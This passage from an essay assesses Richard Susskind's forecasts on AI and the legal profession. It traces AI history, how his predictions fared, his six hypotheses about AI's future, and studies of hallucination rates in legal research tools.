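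In 2018 Susskind left it to traditionalists to show that some processes were valuable in themselves, and said that in general he did not accept this of the courtroom. Rose reports that in 2026 he has shifted slightly, allowing a possible exception for criminal law because society may regard human involvement as "intrinsically important". He also points out that many people cannot afford to go to court. For them the alternative to a machine's decision is often no decision, so they would not get a judge's reasons either.

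### Two waves, or several currents

The Susskinds divide the history of AI into a first wave of hand-written rules, from the late 1950s to the 1980s, and a second wave of systems that rely on data and processing power. This fairly describes what attracted money and attention in each period, but it is less accurate about the research. *Between the Booms* shows that people were building machines that learned from data throughout the first wave.

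Frank Rosenblatt built a neural network, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s. It had a 400-pixel camera and 512 adjustable weights. Training strengthened or weakened the weights until the outputs fitted the examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with one layer of weights could recognise only a very limited range of patterns, and most AI researchers lost interest. In 1986, the year Parliament passed the Latent Damage Act, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a way to train networks with more layers. The method, back-propagation, starts from the error in the output and works backwards to calculate how to adjust each weight.

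IBM's work on speech is even closer to today's language models. In the 1970s a group under Fred Jelinek stopped writing rules of grammar and calculated how likely each English word was to follow another. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. The group needed a huge amount of text to learn from, and used 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions.

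By 1984 IBM's system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, although a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. Susskind was then midway through his doctorate on AI and law. A program was already learning English from lawyers' paperwork, but IBM did not call this work AI, which may help explain why researchers on AI and law did not see it as a rival to their own.

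The sentencing database that judges in British Columbia used was a modest legal version of the same idea. It counted past cases instead of learning from them, but it helped judges with uncertainty in the way Susskind now recommends.

Daniel calls Deep Blue's victory the turning point in the history of AI. He says most researchers before it were "purists" who copied people, and afterwards they became "pragmatists" who cared only about results. But Jelinek's group was already pragmatic two decades earlier. Deep Blue is also an odd landmark for machine learning, which it did not use. Neural networks from Bell Labs went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, the year before Kasparov lost, but neural networks stayed marginal in AI until the 2010s. The match probably changed what people believed computers could do more than how people built them.

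Companies also kept using rules, which they renamed "business logic" in the 1990s. The Susskinds say that many tax and contract-drafting programs still work as their 1980s systems did. About 48 million Americans used online tax software in 2014. As with the pensions cases at the Department of Social Security, a great many people need the same tax rules applied to their own figures, so the cost of writing those rules is small per user.

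Rules and machine learning also work together. AlphaGo's networks suggested the moves, but its programmers had supplied the rules of Go. A legal program could similarly use a language model to read the surveyor's letters and propose the date on which a reasonable owner would have known about the cracks, then apply the six rules from the first section to calculate the deadline. A lawyer could check every step of the calculation, but the deadline could still be wrong if the model had proposed the wrong date.

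## How his forecasts have fared and what he concludes from them

In *The Future of Law* (1996), Susskind argued that technology would transform legal practice and the courts. At the time, only 1 in 25 people in the UK were online and most lawyers had never seen the web, as he points out in an announcement carried by Practice Source. The 2026 anniversary edition reprints the original text unaltered and adds his commentary on each chapter, which makes it a good test of his forecasting.

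### What he predicted in 1996

According to *Future Perfect?* (Widdison, 1996), a review published the same year as the work it discusses, Susskind argued that lawyers were halfway through an information revolution. They had put a huge amount of legal material on computers but had no tools for extracting "all but only" what they needed for a job. Once such tools existed, he expected most lawyers to stop advising clients one at a time and instead build information services that many people could use for a fixed charge each time. People who found lawyers too expensive or impractical, a group he called the "latent legal market", would finally get help, often early enough to avoid a dispute.

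Widdison thought nobody could judge these predictions for a decade or more, but the profession judged them sooner. In January 2020 Susskind told the podcast Law Technology Now that when he claimed lawyers and clients would mostly communicate by email, the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, said he shouldn't be allowed to speak in public.

Many of the predictions had no firm deadline. Widdison thought the book's predictions extended 30 years or more ahead, while Susskind described the book on the podcast as a 20-year prediction. The table lists four forecasts, made in the book or in the two years after it, that were specific enough to check.

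| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| By 2013 the internet will be the first place people go for information or guidance (made in 1998) | Correct, and early |
| Fixed prices will replace hourly billing | Wrong as of 2011 |
| Traditional practice will shrink to a "relatively small fraction" of the profession | Wrong as of 2011 |
| Televisions and computers will widely converge in the UK within three to five years (1998 paperback) | Too early, and still incomplete in 2013 |

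Michael Cross, news editor of the Law Gazette, recalled in 2023 that only 39% of solicitors had internet access at work or at home when Susskind made his internet forecast. The verdicts on billing and traditional practice come from SCL's *Towards ‘Open Lawyering’* (2011), in which the technology lawyer Jeremy Newton reviewed the twelve shifts the book predicted. He found that firms had begun to offer fixed and capped fees but still based them on how long a job would take. His clients seldom wanted to use templates and guidance by themselves, even when the material was free. He admitted that people who hire a specialist firm for their computer contracts are not typical.

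Newton also thought that some predictions had come true for reasons Susskind did not give. For example, lawyers were doing more to prevent disputes, but Newton attributed this to better commercial sense rather than to computers.

Nelson and Simek (2013), in *Back to the Future*, pointed out Susskind's mistaken forecast about televisions but were otherwise impressed. They credited him with foreseeing online hearings, devices the size of a deck of cards, and courts each building software incompatible with the others'. Overall, his forecasts were good on which technologies people would use but poor on how lawyers would organise and charge for their work.

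Susskind judges his own forecasts fairly generously. On the podcast he said he had got the "direction of travel" right and was "probably five years out", though he called some of his successes prosaic. The Society for Computers and Law's *Book Review* of *Tomorrow's Lawyers* quotes his claim that even his fiercest critics would concede he had been right more often than wrong. That may well be true, but a simple count gives the success of email the same weight as the survival of hourly billing. Michael Dollmann, who reviewed the new edition in beck-aktuell's *Rezension "The Future of Law"* (2026), describes the chapter commentaries as self-critical. He concludes that not every forecast came fully true but that the central ones anticipated what happened.

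### A small part for AI

Susskind's forecasts about email and the web were good, but they don't show that he foresaw machine learning. As Cross noticed, AI has only a small role in *The End of Lawyers?* (2008), mainly in a passing reference to Marvin Minsky. Susskind expected other technologies to challenge lawyers, including automated document assembly, online marketplaces for legal services and "embedded legal knowledge", meaning law built into the systems people already use.

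He later illustrated embedded knowledge with the card game patience, in a lecture he gave on the book's twentieth anniversary, reported in SCL's *Has the Future Arrived?* (2016). A player with real cards can cheat by putting a red five on a red six, but a computer version won't allow the move. Such knowledge is a set of hand-written rules, so it has more in common with the Latent Damage System than with ChatGPT. In the same lecture, Susskind said law firms' sudden enthusiasm for AI surprised him.

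In November 2021 he told an audience at ILBF, a legal charity, that by 2030 technologies nobody had yet invented would change everyone's lives. He said he couldn't prove it but knew it in his heart. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later, but he had named no technology, and almost any successful new product would have fitted his forecast.

### Technological myopia and not-us thinking

The lawyers who dismissed email in 1996 judged it by its state at the time. Susskind calls this technological myopia, and he now sees it in people who dwell on the errors of generative AI. He told the American Arbitration Association that a lawyer who wants a tool for today's work is right to ask how often it makes mistakes, but he objects to using those mistakes as a guide to the long term.

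Not-us thinking is the belief that AI will transform every profession except one's own. Richard and Daniel Susskind noticed it while studying eight professions for their 2015 book, when members of each saw far more scope for AI in the others. At least one group must have been wrong, since some profession has to offer the most scope. But the pattern doesn't show which one, because members of a profession that really was hard to automate would say the same thing. Cross, reviewing *How to Think About AI*, suspects that lawyers support the belief with a little technical knowledge, such as the remark that generative AI only predicts text.

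One of Susskind's hosts on the American Arbitration Association's podcast asked whether he had used AI to write the book. He said he hadn't, because it felt like cheating, though a system would probably have improved his draft. He admitted that this was much like the attitude he criticises in lawyers, but argued that readers can take or leave a book, whereas the public depends on the courts.

### Six hypotheses

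Susskind also wants people to keep several futures in view. The Critic's reviewer lists the six hypotheses in his 2025 book about where AI is heading:

1. Hype: the excitement is a fad, and AI will achieve much less than its promoters expect.
2. Generative AI+: today's kind of system keeps improving but doesn't become a general intelligence.
3. Artificial general intelligence (AGI): systems match human performance on all tasks that need our full range of cognitive skills.
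4. Superintelligence: systems become more capable than people.
5. Singularity: people and AI merge.
6. AI evolution: AI replaces humanity and spreads through the universe.

The reviewer says that Susskind was unhappy with the first five hypotheses and concentrated on AI evolution. Most of the other evidence suggests that he focuses on AGI. Paul Morrison, in another review, calls AGI the book's focus and quotes its advice to plan for AGI "arriving between 2030 and 2035". In an interview, *AI Could Reshape Humanity And We Have No Plan For It* (Marr, 2025), Susskind attributed the evolution hypothesis to cosmologists such as Martin Rees. He said he wasn't certain AGI would arrive by 2035, only that the chance was high enough to justify serious preparation. AGI is therefore the future he most wants people to plan for, but he doesn't go as far as predicting it.

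Some other experts give similar dates. According to Thomson Reuters, his book notes that experts who once expected AGI in 20 to 40 years now expect it in 5 to 10.

### Dates that move

His recent forecasts are easier to check than most of those from 1996, because they have dates.

| When | What he expected |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | In the 2020s, technology will replace much traditional legal practice instead of just assisting it |
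| June 2025 | Generative AI will be "entirely reliable" by 2030, and the upheaval in law will come in the 2030s |
| September 2026 | Generative AI will be reliable "for most practical purposes" by the early 2030s, and most systems will need no human supervision |

Between 2020 and 2025, Susskind's predicted date for the upheaval moved about a decade later. His date for reliability also moved later, by a few years at most, and the wording changed from "entirely" to "most practical purposes". That change may mean little, since one version comes from a conversation and the other from a book. But the 2026 forecast is bolder in one respect. Rose quotes Susskind as writing that keeping a human in the loop will "more likely diminish than improve performance".

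A Law Gazette review of the Susskinds' 2015 book remarked that futurologists had been predicting this sort of upheaval in skilled work for 30 years. A 2025 commentary in the Law Gazette pointed out that, nearly 17 years after *The End of Lawyers?*, there were more lawyers than ever. It also quoted Susskind's newer forecast that little work will remain for traditional lawyers by 2035 if the leaders of most AI companies are right about the speed of progress.

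The number of lawyers is a crude measure, because it doesn't show what work they do, and cheaper legal help could bring in new clients who then need a lawyer. The 2008 title also ended in a question mark. Still, Susskind predicted in 1996 that traditional practice would shrink to a small part of the profession. Newton replied in 2011 that this was unlikely to happen in another 15 years either, that is, by 2026, and so far Newton seems to have been right.

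Susskind's explanation is that technology advances faster than people adopt it. In 2025 he dismissed claims that the legal profession had only 18 months left, and expected firms to spend the next two or three years using AI to become more productive and profitable. The explanation is sensible and fits his own record, since his worst misses were about adoption, but he can also use it to account for any delay in the upheaval he predicts.

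### Forecasting an unpredictable future

In the interview where he gave the 2030 date, Susskind also said that "we simply cannot predict how the future is going to unfold". The two statements are consistent because all six hypotheses except hype are compatible with reliable generative AI, so he can expect it without knowing which of the other five is right. He can also plan for AGI without thinking it certain, just as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down.

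His career advice is harder to reconcile with so much uncertainty. He told the same hosts that trying to outperform AI systems as a traditional lawyer, instead of helping to build them, was "a daft career plan". If AI stops short of AGI, or if firms are as slow to change as they were after 1996, a traditional lawyer starting out today could do well for a long time. He also attaches no probabilities to the six hypotheses, so nobody will be able to tell later whether he was overconfident.

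### Were the faults of expert systems temporary?

Susskind's own first wave is the most awkward case for his warning about myopia. Expert systems had obvious faults in the 1980s, such as the cost of acquiring knowledge and the need to leave open-textured terms to the user. Enthusiasts expected to overcome these faults and make money in the 1990s. A sceptic who judged the technology by its faults would have been right not to invest, but wrong to conclude that computers could never give wide-ranging legal guidance. Even so, the system that eventually gave such guidance used a different technique and arrived 34 years after the Latent Damage System went on sale.

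In his 2026 forecast, Susskind expects new methods to augment or replace current systems, so he doesn't assume that developers can fix every fault in large language models. But if they need a new method, his date of the early 2030s is much less certain, because nobody knows how long it will take to invent one.

Susskind's main reason for confidence is the effort going into AI. He told the American Arbitration Association that, given the investment, there was a "minimal" chance that the market would fail to overcome many of today's problems. He told Marr that breakthroughs used to come every five to ten years and now come every six to twelve months. He added that the computing power available for training doubles every six months, or 20 times in a decade, which he called "a 1-billion-fold increase". Twenty doublings would actually be about a million-fold increase (2^20 is 1,048,576). Even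 that enormous increase would not by itself guarantee fewer legal errors.

Expert systems failed despite their funding, but they had far less of it than today's AI. According to Dollmann, Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta is betting up to $200 billion on AI. That is dozens of times the cost of Britain's whole Alvey Programme, even after inflation, and Meta is only one company. The recent results are also much better than anything the first wave produced. Susskind has the stronger case here, although it supports the direction of his forecast more than its date.

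### How reliable legal AI is

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it. Depending on the tool, 17% to 33% of answers were hallucinations, and GPT-4, a general-purpose model, did worse. Two of the researchers, Dan Ho and Mirac Suzgun, discuss the problem in Stanford Law School's *AI, Liability, and Hallucinations in a Changing Tech and Law Environment*, at a time when more lawyers are being sanctioned for filing invented cases.

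A later test produced better results for AI. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three specialist legal products with lawyers on about 200 questions of US law. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Different people set and marked the two tests, so the scores don't measure progress from one to the other. Both tests predate the models of late 2026, which are considerably stronger. Still, the results suggest that a system can make many mistakes and do better than the people it might replace.

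Supervision can also fail. The Law Gazette reports that in *Cork v Smith*, an associate at the law firm Pinsent Masons used AI to produce court documents with faulty citations. The lawyers running the case didn't know the associate had used it, and the firm apologised and referred itself to the regulator. The Gazette's commentary blames governance, since anyone who had checked the citations could have corrected them. One incident can't establish how often such errors occur, but it shows why lawyers still need to check AI's work.

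Susskind could be right that human supervision will eventually do more harm than good, though the claim sounds odd next to a case like that. Suppose a lawyer reviewing AI answers catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly "corrects" 2% of the right ones. The review cuts the error rate to about 10% if the system is wrong 17% of the time, but raises it to about 2.5% if the system is wrong only 1% of the time. With these invented figures, the review adds more errors than it removes once the system's error rate falls below about 4%.
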